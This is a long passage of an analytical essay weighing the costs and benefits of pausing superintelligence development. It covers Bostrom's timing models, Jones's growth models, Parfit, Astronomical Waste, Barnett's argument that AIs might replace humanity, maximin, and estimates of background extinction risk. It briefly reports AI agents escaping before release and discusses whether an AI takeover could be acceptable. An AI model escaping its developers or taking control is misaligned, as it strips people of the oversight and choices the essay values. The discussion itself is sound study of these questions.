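In one of his scenarios, the system already exists. Research lowers the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the following year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. The first two stages, which last 1.3 years in total, cut the risk almost in half. The best pause is 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more. If the risk starts at 50%, the system would still have about a 26% chance of killing everyone when developers launched it.

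These rapid gains can also be a reason to build the system sooner and then pause before deploying it, advice Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another scenario, superintelligence is five years away and research lowers the risk by 5% a year in the meantime. If the risk starts at 20%, the best plan is to build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years before deploying it.

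The advice relies on two assumptions that could easily be wrong. The first is that there will be a burst of safety progress, which is plausible but which nobody has yet been able to measure. The second is that all the danger arises at launch, so a finished superintelligence is harmless while it stays in the laboratory. If a superintelligence could escape before its release, as OpenAI's agents did, hurrying to build it would bring the danger forward, and the pause might come too late.

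Bostrom also models safety tests that more dangerous systems are more likely to fail. In the first scenario above, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. With faster safety progress in the later years, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk. Developers do best if they decide in advance what results would justify a launch, rather than fixing a date. But testing helps only if they are willing to hold back a system that fails.

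### Extra income and extra years

AI might also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones modelled a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but has the same chance of causing extinction every year. At 1% a year, for example, the cumulative chance of extinction would reach 18% after 20 years and 33% after 40.

According to Bostrom's summary, how long the planner should run the AI depends heavily on how fast extra income loses its value as people get richer. The planner can accept a much larger total risk if the AI also lowers death rates. A family that already has a comfortable home gains little from a second one, while extinction would take all their remaining years. Lower death rates can justify more of that risk because they give people more years to live.

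Jones argued in *Life and Growth* (2016) that economic growth can be a reason for caution. Richer people care more about staying alive and less about further income, so a rich society may do best to restrain growth or direct research towards saving lives. The person-affecting case for taking large risks with AI therefore depends mostly on AI's medical benefits. An AI that doubled everyone's income but cured nobody would justify taking much less risk.

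### Would superintelligence bring long life soon?

Nobody knows whether superintelligence could stop people ageing, but Bostrom assumes it would do so as soon as developers launched it. He doubts slightly weaker AI would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments must go through long clinical trials and reach patients around the world. Superintelligence might shorten the trials, but factories and hospitals would still need time to make and deliver the treatments.

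If treatments took ten years to reach patients after the launch, a one-year delay would still lead to an extra year of deaths, but those deaths would come ten years later. People who will die within the next ten years would lose nothing by the delay, because no treatment would have reached them anyway. Patients who are already dying, to whom advocates of speed often appeal, may therefore have the least to gain from an earlier launch.

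The comparison also depends on how many deaths superintelligence would prevent. If it prevented only a quarter of all deaths, a year's delay would cause a quarter as many deaths. In the one-year example above, waiting would be better if it lowered the risk by more than about 0.15 percentage points, instead of 0.6.

The new treatments might not reach everyone. If only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires got to live for 1,400 years, average remaining life across the world's population would rise by about four and a half hours, and a one in 80,000 risk of extinction would cancel the gain. Bostrom discusses how the best timing differs between groups, but his calculations assume that everyone shares in the longer life.

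Medicine might also defeat ageing without superintelligence, which Bostrom agrees would justify a much longer wait. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, because most people now alive could expect to see it. Some readers fairly complained that he never estimates how likely such medical progress is, although he models many rates of safety progress. Bostrom replied that longevity research has been slow so far but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which is another reason to pause late rather than early.

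### Killing 97% of people so that 3% can live longer

Bostrom mentions in a footnote that the risk in his calculations could stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies, instead of the chance that everyone dies. One reader saw an awkward consequence. If a launch were certain to kill 97% of people and the remaining 3% then lived for 1,400 years, the average would be

0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years,

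which is more than the present 40. By the simple test, developers should go ahead. Almost everyone would call that an atrocity. Yet the original gamble seems even worse, because it would probably leave no survivors at all.

Bostrom answered that the simple test shows only that launching would raise life expectancy, and was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. His later models take more into account. He added that there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from letting technology advance, even if the totals are the same. Killing people at random would also leave people with extremely unequal lives, which some people consider bad in itself.

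The reader replied that the later models have the same problem at lower percentages. If the risk starts at 50% and research cuts it by 5% a year, the basic timing model favours launching while the risk is still 32%. Few people would agree to kill 32% of humanity for certain so that the rest could live much longer. This objection defeats the view that higher average life expectancy is enough reason to launch. It doesn't show that deaths caused by delay count for nothing, and anyone who opposes the gamble still has to say how much weight those deaths deserve.

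### Killing, letting die and consent

Many people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them. If they are right, deaths caused by AI should count for more than deaths from disease during a pause, and a smaller improvement in safety would justify waiting than if both counted equally.

Readers of Bostrom's paper disagreed about whether a pause in AI development would harm people or only fail to save them. One said that delayed medical progress is a lost benefit, not a harm, since nobody would sue a scientist for retiring a year before discovering a cure. Another replied that a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating does harm the patient, and that a government that forbids AI research is more like the gunman than the scientist.

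A government that imposes a pause falls between the two. Like the gunman, it uses force to stop someone from helping. But the surgeon knows how to save the patient, whereas an AI company has no cure yet and may endanger everyone while looking for one. Police would be right to stop a surgeon whose experimental operation might blow up the hospital. The distinction between killing and letting die therefore gives some support to caution, even when a government imposes it.

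A patient can also refuse surgery, whereas the world's population has not agreed to the development of superintelligence. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent at all, and calls the omission shockingly elitist. He concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a complete ban, but thinks developers should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

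When another reader raised the patient's right to choose, Bostrom replied that an adviser can explain the risks of an operation without deciding for the patient. Similarly, people can study the consequences of launching superintelligence regardless of who should decide whether to launch it. That is a good defence of publishing the analysis, but it doesn't give any developer permission to act on it.

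The surgery comparison is weakest here because it treats humanity as one patient, when a frail 85-year-old and a healthy 10-year-old would have to undergo the same operation on the same day. Bostrom acknowledges that their interests conflict, because people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. If policymakers give extra weight to whoever is worst off, as some moral philosophers recommend, the best launch date is earlier.

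Some people would give less weight to the old, arguing that anyone who reaches about 70 has already had a full life. Bostrom thinks this confuses old age with the ill health that now comes with it. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

A pause also raises a problem of consent. A dying woman who would accept the risk of launching superintelligence has not agreed to wait, and a majority vote would overrule either her or the people who refuse that risk. But waiting leaves her with whatever chances she had without superintelligence, while launching could kill people who refused the risk and would otherwise have lived for decades.

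Häggström also doubts that most people want what the calculations assume. He expects that the average person, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would not say 95%, 20% or even 1%, and that most would find the question absurd. This is a guess, and people might think differently if they were seriously ill. But an analyst who overrides people's stated wishes in order to lengthen their lives is being paternalistic, and in this case the attempt might kill them.

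### What Bostrom claims to have shown

Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Nobody controls when superintelligence arrives, and a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, for instance by becoming a permanent ban. He has said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view, all things considered, but thinks it may deserve a place in a more complicated ethical theory.

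Häggström finds these disclaimers too convenient. Bostrom made his name partly by arguing that humanity's long future matters enormously, yet he has now published a calculation that ignores that future and left the one that includes it for later. Häggström fears that AI executives will read the paper as permission to hurry. Some of the paper's wording encourages that misuse. It calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without qualification, although the analogy depends on leaving future people out.

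The calculations also treat death as the worst outcome. Several readers pointed out that AI might instead leave people alive in permanent servitude or misery, which would make a failed launch worse than the models assume. But Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. If the survivors had lives worth living, people could accept a higher chance of misalignment than his figures for extinction suggest.

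## Is human extinction a different kind of loss from a great many deaths?

In his 2026 calculations, Bostrom counts human extinction as about eight billion deaths and nothing more. Many people feel that this leaves out most of the loss. But every death is final, including that of a patient who dies during a pause in AI development, so if extinction is worse than the sum of its deaths, something other than finality must make it worse. It might be the loss of everyone who would have lived later, or the end of all human choices. Or perhaps people should decide more cautiously when extinction is possible and nobody knows the odds.

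### Killing 99% and killing everyone

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of the world's people and one that kills everyone. Both wars are worse than peace, and the second is worse than the first. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Derek Parfit*.

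In a world of 8.2 billion people, the first war would kill about 8.1 billion and leave 82 million, roughly the population of Germany. Killing the survivors would increase the number of deaths by only 1%. But the survivors could have had children, and humanity might have lasted for millions of years.

The comparison assumes that the survivors would recover. If they died out after a few generations, the two wars would differ much less. An AI that had deliberately killed 99% of humanity would probably not let the rest rebuild, so with AI the important difference may be between recoverable and unrecoverable failures.

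Humanity could recover from the deaths during a pause in AI development. At today's rate, 620 million people would die in ten years, or about 7.6% of the world's population. Their deaths would be a terrible loss if AI could have saved them, but other people would go on having children. If Parfit is right, extinction would be worse than these deaths by much more than the difference in numbers.

Someone with a person-affecting view can reject his ranking, because people who are never born don't miss anything and a couple who decide against having children wrong nobody. Parfit (2017) discussed this thought as the principle that an act can't be wrong if it is worse for no one. He pointed out that the principle would allow everyone alive to choose to have no children and so end human history. He thought this was deeply mistaken, given what people might achieve over the next million or billion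 years. But the example won't persuade a reader who sees nothing wrong with a childless last generation, provided everyone really did choose it.

### A delay of ten million years

Delay also irreversibly wastes energy. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) pointed out that stars are burning up energy that people could use if they had spread beyond Earth. He supposed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has 10¹³ stars and that each could support 10¹⁰ people. That makes 10²³ people at a time, so every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion possible lives.

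This looks like an overwhelming argument for speed. Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, because extinction would lose all of those lives. Galaxies last for billions of years. If people could use the supercluster for a billion years, a delay of *D* years would lose a fraction *D*/1,000,000,000 of the total, while one percentage point of existential risk loses 1% of it on average. The two are equal when

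*D* = 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10,000,000 years.

So reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, or more if the stars last longer. By the same arithmetic, a one-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one part in a billion. In the previous section's example, which counted only people alive today, the same pause had to lower the risk by about 0.6 percentage points, which is six million times as much.

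Both losses in Bostrom's comparison are irreversible, but one is vastly larger. His result holds only if future lives would be worth living and count about as much as present ones. It doesn't depend on the exact figure of 10²³ future lives, because that number appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out.

The same essay reached a different conclusion for people with a person-affecting view. If nobody now alive could live long enough to benefit from settling space, existing people would lose an average of about 40 years of life each in an extinction. Bostrom thought that was a huge disaster, but comparable in scale to world poverty, hunger and disease. If some existing people could live that long, they would have reason to want both safety and speed, and would have to trade one against the other. He tried to work out that trade-off in his 2026 models.

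### Would AIs carry on in our place?

Longtermists, who give great weight to how the far future turns out, often use *Astronomical Waste* to argue for slowing AI development. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, objects that the argument applies better to asteroids than to AI. A large enough asteroid would leave a nearly lifeless planet, whereas an AI that killed everyone would still exist afterwards and might build its own civilisation and spread through space. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the eight billion people who died, but the resources of space would still be used.

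If that is right, the remaining comparison is between the people AI might kill and the people it might save. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point. This is reasonable on a person-affecting view. One percentage point of extinction risk means 82 million expected deaths, whereas 620 million people would die from all causes over ten years, although AI would not have prevented all of those deaths. Bostrom's 2003 calculation implies that even a ten-million-year delay would be worth accepting for the same one-point reduction.

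In the comments, David Denkenberger replied that Barnett's argument works only if a future run by AIs would be worth almost exactly as much as one run by people. With 10²³ lives at stake, a difference in value of one part in ten trillion would equal ten billion lives, more than the number of people now alive.

Denkenberger's reply shows that the choice between the two futures matters enormously, but not which future is better. If AIs would make better use of the stars than people would, the same arithmetic is a reason to let them take over. Anyone who uses it to argue for caution needs a reason to expect that an AI takeover would make the future worse.

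One possible reason is that the AIs might not be conscious, in which case even a magnificent civilisation could have no value to the AIs in it. Barnett thinks this worry rests on confusion about consciousness, since there is no obvious reason why a mind must be biological. Another commenter, Dylan Richardson, replied that even conscious AIs might be very unlike people. They might have only brief flashes of experience, or suffer until rewarded, and they might never build a civilisation.

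Another reason is that this kind of takeover happens only if developers fail to give an AI the goals they intended, so nobody would have chosen that AI as a successor for its kindness or wisdom. It might still have some human values, since developers train these systems largely on what people have written. That is a reason for hope, but it falls far short of showing that the two futures would be equally good.

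AI could also cause extinction without leaving a successor. Toby Tremlett gave the example of terrorists who use AI to design a biological weapon before AIs can survive without people. If the weapon killed everyone, the power stations would soon fail and the computers would stop. Tremlett considers this unlikely, but it would leave nobody from Earth to use the resources of other stars, just as extinction by an asteroid would.

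### Can anyone predict a billion years ahead?

Barnett's other main objection is that nobody can foresee a policy's effects over such long periods. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do in twenty or thirty years, and hardly anyone would support a terrible war because someone calculated that it would bring great benefits over the next billion years. To justify a pause by its effects on the distant future, its supporters would have to show that those effects won't fade over time.

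Extinction seems to be an exception, because if humanity died out this century it would still be extinct in a billion years. Charlie Guthmann, another commenter, added that some long-range predictions are easier than others. An observer five million years ago could not have foreseen much about human history, but if told that humans would appear, they might have guessed that humans would dominate chimpanzees.

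Preventing extinction now does not guarantee that humanity survives later. Barnett argues that if people are bound to lose control to AI eventually, a pause that prevents a takeover this decade only postpones it.

The value of a pause then depends on how long people would keep control. Suppose that, even after a successful pause, humanity had a 0.1% chance each year of dying out or losing control for good. Its future would last 1,000 years on average, and one percentage point of risk would be worth a delay of

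0.01 × 1,000 = 10 years,

instead of ten million. With a future that short, someone who cared equally about all generations would be undecided about the trade that Barnett rejects.

But nobody knows that the danger will continue at that rate. Suppose there is a 1% chance that humanity will become safe and then last for a billion years. That possibility alone makes the expected length of the future about ten million years, so avoiding one percentage point of risk is worth a delay of about 100,000 years. Denkenberger made a similar reply to Barnett, arguing that even if people were 99.9999999% certain to lose control eventually, the remaining chance would still involve astronomical stakes.

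This calculation is valid, but it has the weakness of any that multiplies a tiny chance by an enormous value. Barnett's doubts about forecasting are therefore a good reason not to take the ten-million-year figure literally, but a weaker reason to ignore future generations altogether. Someone who expected humanity to last only 10,000 more years, about as long as people have farmed, would still accept a century's delay to lower the risk by one percentage point.

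Guthmann also objected that Barnett can't treat the harms of AI as unknowable while taking its benefits for granted. Barnett would presumably reply that cures would arrive within decades, when forecasts are less hopeless. But the forecasts that matter most to this dispute also cover only the next few years, because they concern whether a new AI will kill everyone soon after its launch. The distant future is relevant only to how much that would matter.

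### What the end of all choices adds

People can correct a mistaken pause in AI development, but nobody would be left to correct a mistake that caused extinction. This may not be a further loss on top of the deaths and the generations never born, though it can seem like one.

Whether it is depends on how carefully someone has measured the loss in the first place. Suppose people can't tell whether a civilisation of AIs would be wonderful, with a value of 240, or empty, with a value of 0, and they think the two are equally likely. A future under human control is worth 100. The AI civilisation is then worth

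0.5 × 240 + 0.5 × 0 = 120

on average, so it looks better to let the AIs take over, leaving aside the people they might kill. But people who stay in control may find out which kind of AI they have, and hand over only if the result would be wonderful. That is worth

0.5 × 240 + 0.5 × 100 = 170.

A planner who compared 120 with 100 would have made the mistake that Henry found in the plans for the Paris ring road. People can hand over power later, but they probably couldn't take it back. So even someone who agrees that AIs might make better use of the universe than people has a reason to keep humans in control for now.

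The example assumes that people would learn the truth and act on it. If they did so with probability *w*, staying in control would be worth 100 + 70*w*, which exceeds 120 only if *w* is above about 0.29. People have often been slow to recognise that others' interests count, and they might refuse to hand over control even if they should.

The extra 70 units in the example are the value of the later choice, so losing all later choices is part of the size of the loss. If a calculation already includes those units, adding a separate penalty for ending all choices counts the same loss twice. The loss of later choices deserves special attention mainly because people who compare simple averages tend to leave it out.

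On a person-affecting view, extinction adds much less to the loss. A policy that will certainly kill 10% of the world's people and one that has a 10% chance of killing everyone both cause 820 million expected deaths. After the first, more than seven billion people remain, and they may learn from what happened and use it to save one another. That advantage matters even to someone who cares only about existing people, but it doesn't help those who have already died, and it lasts only as long as today's population does.

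Existing people may also care about what happens after they die. Bostrom acknowledged in 2003 that, on a person-affecting view, extinction could be bad because it makes past or present lives go worse. Someone who spends forty years compiling a dictionary of a dying language would have wasted much of that effort if nobody was left to read it. Losses like this make extinction somewhat worse than the same number of separate deaths, but it is hard to believe they make it a million times worse.

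### Deciding when nobody knows the odds

Some people defend caution without claiming that extinction is a special kind of loss. They argue that ordinary calculation doesn't work when nobody knows the probabilities, and that a more cautious rule should replace it.

In addition to his principle for irreversible harms, Sunstein proposed a principle for catastrophes, which calls for precautions against the worst outcomes. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives three grounds for it. People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only much later. Sometimes nobody can say how likely the catastrophe is.

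Only the last of these is a reason to depart from expected value, since the others are reasons to calculate it properly and act on it. Sunstein also qualified the principle, warning in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* that in some cases eliminating the worst outcome causes far more serious problems than it solves.

Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty without known probabilities, which the economist Frank Knight distinguished from measurable risk in 1921. Sunstein suggested in 2024 that AI may be an example. He asked whether the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and saw no good basis for choosing. He thinks pure cases are rare, because regulators can usually at least say that a probability falls within a range, for example between 1% and 5%.

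A rough range for how much a pause would reduce risk is sometimes enough to decide whether to pause. Suppose researchers knew only that a year's pause would lower the risk of extinction by between 0.1 and 3 percentage points. Someone who used the person-affecting threshold of about 0.6 points would not know whether to pause, because that threshold falls inside the range. The threshold from *Astronomical Waste* is far below the range, so someone who used it would pause. But if the range ran from −0.5 to 3, because the pause might raise the risk by handing the lead to a reckless developer, neither person would have an easy answer.

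### When maximin makes sense

The best-known rule for Knightian uncertainty is maximin, which compares only the worst outcomes and which Phillips-Robins rejected. An article in Lawfare, an American website on law and security, argues that AI is a prime case for maximin because AI carries a meaningful risk of catastrophe that nobody can quantify well. Sunstein's *Maximin* (2020) calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general but attractive in certain conditions, such as when the worst outcomes are very bad and not improbable. In that case, an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits may recommend the same precautions, so the rule adds little.

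The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gave a simple example in favour of maximin. Option A will either give you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either give you $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each result is, you should choose B. Gardiner took his conditions for using the rule from John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice:

- nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes;
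- those who choose care little for anything they might gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic. According to the philosopher Hopster, scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree. Without this limit, someone could use maximin to forbid almost anything by imagining a disaster.

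An AI pause may well satisfy the first and third of Gardiner's conditions, but the second is harder to meet. A healthy person of 30 might care little about getting AI medicine at 40 instead of 35, but a patient with two years to live cares about it more than anything. Sunstein raises the same problem for climate policy, since people can't be indifferent to much more expensive energy. The condition is easier to meet on an impersonal view, because ten years is a tiny part of humanity's future. So people who disagree about whether future generations count will disagree about whether Gardiner's conditions hold.

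Ignoring the condition leads to bad decisions. Sunstein imagines a new technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million. A regulator following maximin would ban it. He also imagines a society facing a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability. If it paid to eliminate each one, it might become poor and have nothing left to spend on dangers it knew to be likely.

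Phillips-Robins pointed out that even when the conditions hold, maximin gives no reason to prefer one option over another if both have the same worst outcome. Building AI and never building it would both have extinction as their worst outcome if humanity could also die out without AI, for example in a pandemic that better medicine would have stopped. Picking the option less likely to end in extinction would break the tie, but that requires the probabilities that maximin was supposed to do without.

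Maximin doesn't support a temporary pause either, because superintelligence might still kill everyone after the pause ended. It could favour only a permanent ban, and only if extinction without AI were too unlikely to count as realistic. Most supporters of a pause don't want a permanent ban, and they are better off arguing from expected value.

Sunstein's own position is less simple than maximin. He suggests asking how much worse one option's worst outcome is than the other's, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. He thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and it would be imprudent to wait and learn, and he names AI as a possible case. He adds, "if we end up taking too many precautions, well, so be it". That attitude is easier to defend when excessive precautions waste money than when they lead to needless deaths, as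 a government's excessive precautions with AI might.

### How much future people have to count

The claim that extinction is vastly worse than the deaths it involves therefore depends on an impersonal view. Someone with a person-affecting view can still prefer a smaller disaster that leaves survivors able to correct their mistakes, and can follow a cautious rule when doing so means the decision-makers give up little. But neither reason settles whether to accept hundreds of millions of deaths during a long delay.

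Few people hold either view in its pure form. If each of 10²³ future people counted for only a trillionth as much as a living person, they would still outweigh everyone alive today by more than ten to one. Critics of longtermism find this repellent because it treats eight billion real people as negligible.

One compromise is to cap the total value given to the future. Suppose humanity's whole future is worth exactly as much as the lives of everyone now alive. In the one-year example, with a starting risk of 20%, waiting would then be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than about 0.3 percentage points, half the person-affecting figure. If the future counted ten times as much as the present, the threshold would be about 0.06 points. Any such cap is arbitrary, but this one gives future generations real weight while still counting the loss to patients who are dying now. A pause would still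 have to reduce the risk measurably to be justified.

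## Could slowing AI cause lasting stagnation or leave other dangers in place?

Some opponents of an AI pause argue that it could deprive humanity of the long future that supporters want to protect. They make two claims, which need different evidence. One is that a civilisation that gave up AI might stagnate for ever. The other is that a delay would leave people exposed for longer to nuclear war, engineered viruses and other dangers that advanced AI might remove. A ten-year pause could prolong those dangers without causing lasting stagnation.

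### When stagnation is an existential catastrophe

In 2013 Bostrom sorted existential catastrophes into four classes. The first is human extinction. The second is permanent stagnation, in which people survive but never develop most of the technology that is physically possible. In the other two, people develop that technology but either use it badly from the start or use it well for a time and then ruin their prospects. Bostrom would count permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe even if everyone lived as comfortably as people in Denmark do now. That outcome might be far less bad than extinction, since billions of people could go on living good lives.

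In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill discusses how stagnation could happen without anyone choosing it. According to Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a critical reading of the book, he argues that discoveries become harder to make and that people have fewer children as countries get richer. People make the easy discoveries first, so the world needs more and more researchers to keep technology advancing at the same rate. If the population shrinks, the number of researchers will eventually shrink too.

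Bella Caledonia's *Thinking of Tomorrow from Today* (2022) reports MacAskill's projection that the world's population will peak at 9 to 11 billion later this century. By his figures, if women everywhere then have 1.5 children on average, as they already do in parts of Europe, only 100 million people will be left in 500 years. At that rate, each generation is about 30% smaller than the one before, so a population shrinks by about 99% in 14 generations. Innovation would fall to almost nothing unless AI took over the research, which it could do because people can copy software much faster than they can raise and train scientists.

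Nobody can forecast birth rates for 500 years. Groups with large families would make up a growing share of the population, and might end the decline long before the population fell to 100 million. But even a small chance of a very long stagnation greatly raises its expected length. If there is an 80% chance that stagnation lasts 300 years and a 20% chance that it lasts 20,000, the expected length is 4,240 years.

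### What could make a delay permanent?

A pause in AI development leads to permanent stagnation only if something prevents people from ever resuming. A ten-year pause is too short for falling birth rates to do that. Most of the engineers who built today's models would still be young enough to work, and research outside AI could continue during the pause.

A century is longer than anyone's career, so people would have to relearn much of the work from written records. The population would probably be past its peak. But there would still be billions of people, and a shortage of workers would give them a stronger reason to want AI than people have now.

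Stagnation would last forever only if some obstacle to progress never went away. One possibility is a collapse from which people could not rebuild. MacAskill wants to leave oil and gas in the ground partly so that survivors could industrialise again. Another is what the philosopher Toby Ord calls a "world in chains", which Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* describes as a worldwide totalitarian government that uses surveillance and indoctrination to make resistance impossible. Advanced AI would make such surveillance easier, so this danger isn't simply a reason to build it sooner. A separate problem is that governments might never lift their restrictions on AI.

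On an impersonal view, a century's delay is almost nothing compared with a permanent one. If the stars could be used for a billion years, as in Bostrom's 2003 calculation, a one-in-a-thousand chance of never using them is 10,000 times as bad as a certain delay of a century. On a person-affecting view, the two delays differ little, because nearly everyone now alive would die in either case.

### Why standing still can be dangerous

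Gan compares AI development to a mountaineering expedition. State risk is like the danger of each day spent high up, and transition risk is like the danger of each stretch climbed. Slower climbers spend more days on the mountain but still have to climb the same stretches. If they stop halfway for good, they avoid the dangers near the summit, but sooner or later a storm will probably kill them.

Suppose humanity has a 0.1% chance of extinction each year from dangers other than AI. It then has a 90% chance of surviving a century, a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years, and about a one in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. A civilisation that stopped all technological progress would therefore probably die out eventually, unless it found another way to become safer.

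Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress usually makes humanity safer in the long run. In their simplest model, the danger in any year depends only on how advanced technology is. Humanity passes through each level once, so faster progress means spending less time at each.

For example, suppose the present stage will last 30 years, with a 0.1% risk each year. A more dangerous stage will follow, lasting 20 years at 0.5% a year, and after that humanity will be safe. The yearly risks add up to 3% + 10% = 13%. If people reach the dangerous stage ten years sooner, they also leave it ten years sooner. The total falls to 12% because they skip ten years of the present stage.

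If the danger never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain in the long run, whatever the speed of progress. So in this model, faster progress either lowers the total risk or leaves it unchanged.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue, like the economist Charles Jones, that richer people will give up more consumption for safety, so the yearly risk may first rise and then fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. But the risk falls fast enough to make long-run survival possible only if each doubling of people's consumption adds less to their welfare than the last.

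In their illustration, which is not a forecast, the yearly risk of catastrophe is about 0.1% now and starts to fall around the middle of the century. Humanity has a 65% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. Jumping ahead by ten years skips just over one percentage point of risk, but it raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, because some of the futures it saves would end in a later catastrophe anyway.

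Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in a revised version of their paper that the rate of technological growth with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". 2PM's business newsletter *Strategy* (2026) takes the paper to show that caution should guide the direction of development rather than slow it. But a rate above zero could still be slower than today's, so slowing down could reduce risk without stopping growth.

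### Which assumptions matter for AI

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result depends on the danger being a state risk. If each new technology instead carries a fixed transition risk, going faster brings that risk forward without changing the total. If developing several technologies at once is more dangerous than developing them one after another, going faster increases the total risk. That could easily be true of AI, because companies that rush out new systems have less time to learn from one before they build the next.

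The result also requires every technology to speed up together, including the protective ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which technology speeds up but safety measures improve only with time. Faster progress can then turn an avoidable catastrophe into a certain one. Most supporters of an AI pause think we are in this position, because they expect alignment researchers to need a certain number of years. Their opponents can reply, as Bostrom does, that researchers will learn fastest once they have more advanced systems to study. Whether slowing AI adds to the total risk depends largely on which side is right.

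The Kuznets curve holds only if governments spend their countries' wealth on safety. Rival countries don't necessarily give up nuclear weapons as they get richer, for example. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the 2020 version of the model tied the danger to how much people consume, although new technology is the likelier source of the worst risks. The 2024 version ties the danger to technology. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, another review of the earlier work, found that equally reasonable assumptions could overturn most of that work's conclusions, but not the more limited one that people who are better off will care more about protecting their future.

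Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies, since stricter regulation is one of the main ways growth lowers risk in their model. They assume that governments choose the best policy, and concede that bad policy could weaken or even reverse the result.

### What a ten-year delay would cost

If the chance of extinction from other dangers is 0.1% a year, delaying superintelligence by ten years exposes humanity to about a 1% risk of extinction from those dangers. As a rough rule, the delay makes humanity safer only if it lowers the risk of extinction from AI by more than one percentage point.

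The exact figure is slightly lower, because superintelligence might kill everyone whether or not humanity first survived the delay. Suppose, as in the earlier one-year example, that the AI risk starts at 20% and falls by *x* during the delay. Waiting is safer if

0.999¹⁰ × (0.80 + *x*) > 0.80,

which means that *x* must be greater than about 0.8 percentage points. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of background risk, meaning the risk from everything except AI.

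| Background risk per year | Background risk over ten years | Fall in AI risk needed to justify the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.08 points |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.8 points |
| 1% | 9.6% | 8.5 points |

If other dangers carry a 0.01% risk of catastrophe each year, almost any useful safety research would justify a ten-year delay in AI. If they carry a 1% risk each year, the research would have to cut the risk from AI from 20% to 11.5% to justify the same delay.

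These figures leave out deaths from ageing and disease. They also assume that a safe superintelligence would end all the other dangers as soon as developers launched it. If it could end only half of them, the delay would need to achieve only about half as much.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, offers a simpler rule. Delay tends to reduce total existential risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all other existential risks combined, and to increase it otherwise. The rule is rough because the speed of safety progress also matters. If AI risk was 20% and would still be 20% after ten more years of research, waiting would only increase the total risk, however small the other risks were.

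### How large is the background risk?

Natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes pose very little risk of human extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite research that puts humanity's natural risk of extinction below one in 870,000 a year, based on past natural disasters and how long other mammal species have lasted. Over ten years, that comes to less than 0.0012%.

Human-made dangers are harder to estimate because there is no long record of them. The economist Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1% a year is well known, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose their own numbers to match it. But in his 2006 review of climate policy, Stern assumed this figure, rather than measuring it, to decide how much weight to give future generations.

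In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next century at one in ten. His estimates for other dangers were one in 30 for engineered pandemics, one in 30 for unforeseen human-made dangers, one in 50 for other human-made dangers, and about one in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. Without AI, these add up to about 9% over the century, or roughly 0.09% a year. By this estimate, a ten-year delay in AI would expose humanity to a little less than a 1% chance of catastrophe from the other dangers.

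Ord's numbers are one careful person's judgement, and nearly all of the 9% comes from dangers that barely exist yet or that nobody has identified. Bostrom expects the background risk to rise as people develop other powerful technologies, which would make the later years of a delay more dangerous than the earlier ones. But a constant risk of 1% a year would mean a 63% chance of catastrophe within a century, far above Ord's estimate even with AI included.

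Events that humanity would survive can also make a delay more dangerous. McAleese notes that a war could increase the risk from AI. A government fighting for its survival might launch a superintelligence that it would have tested for longer in peacetime.

### Does slowing AI leave everything else unchanged?

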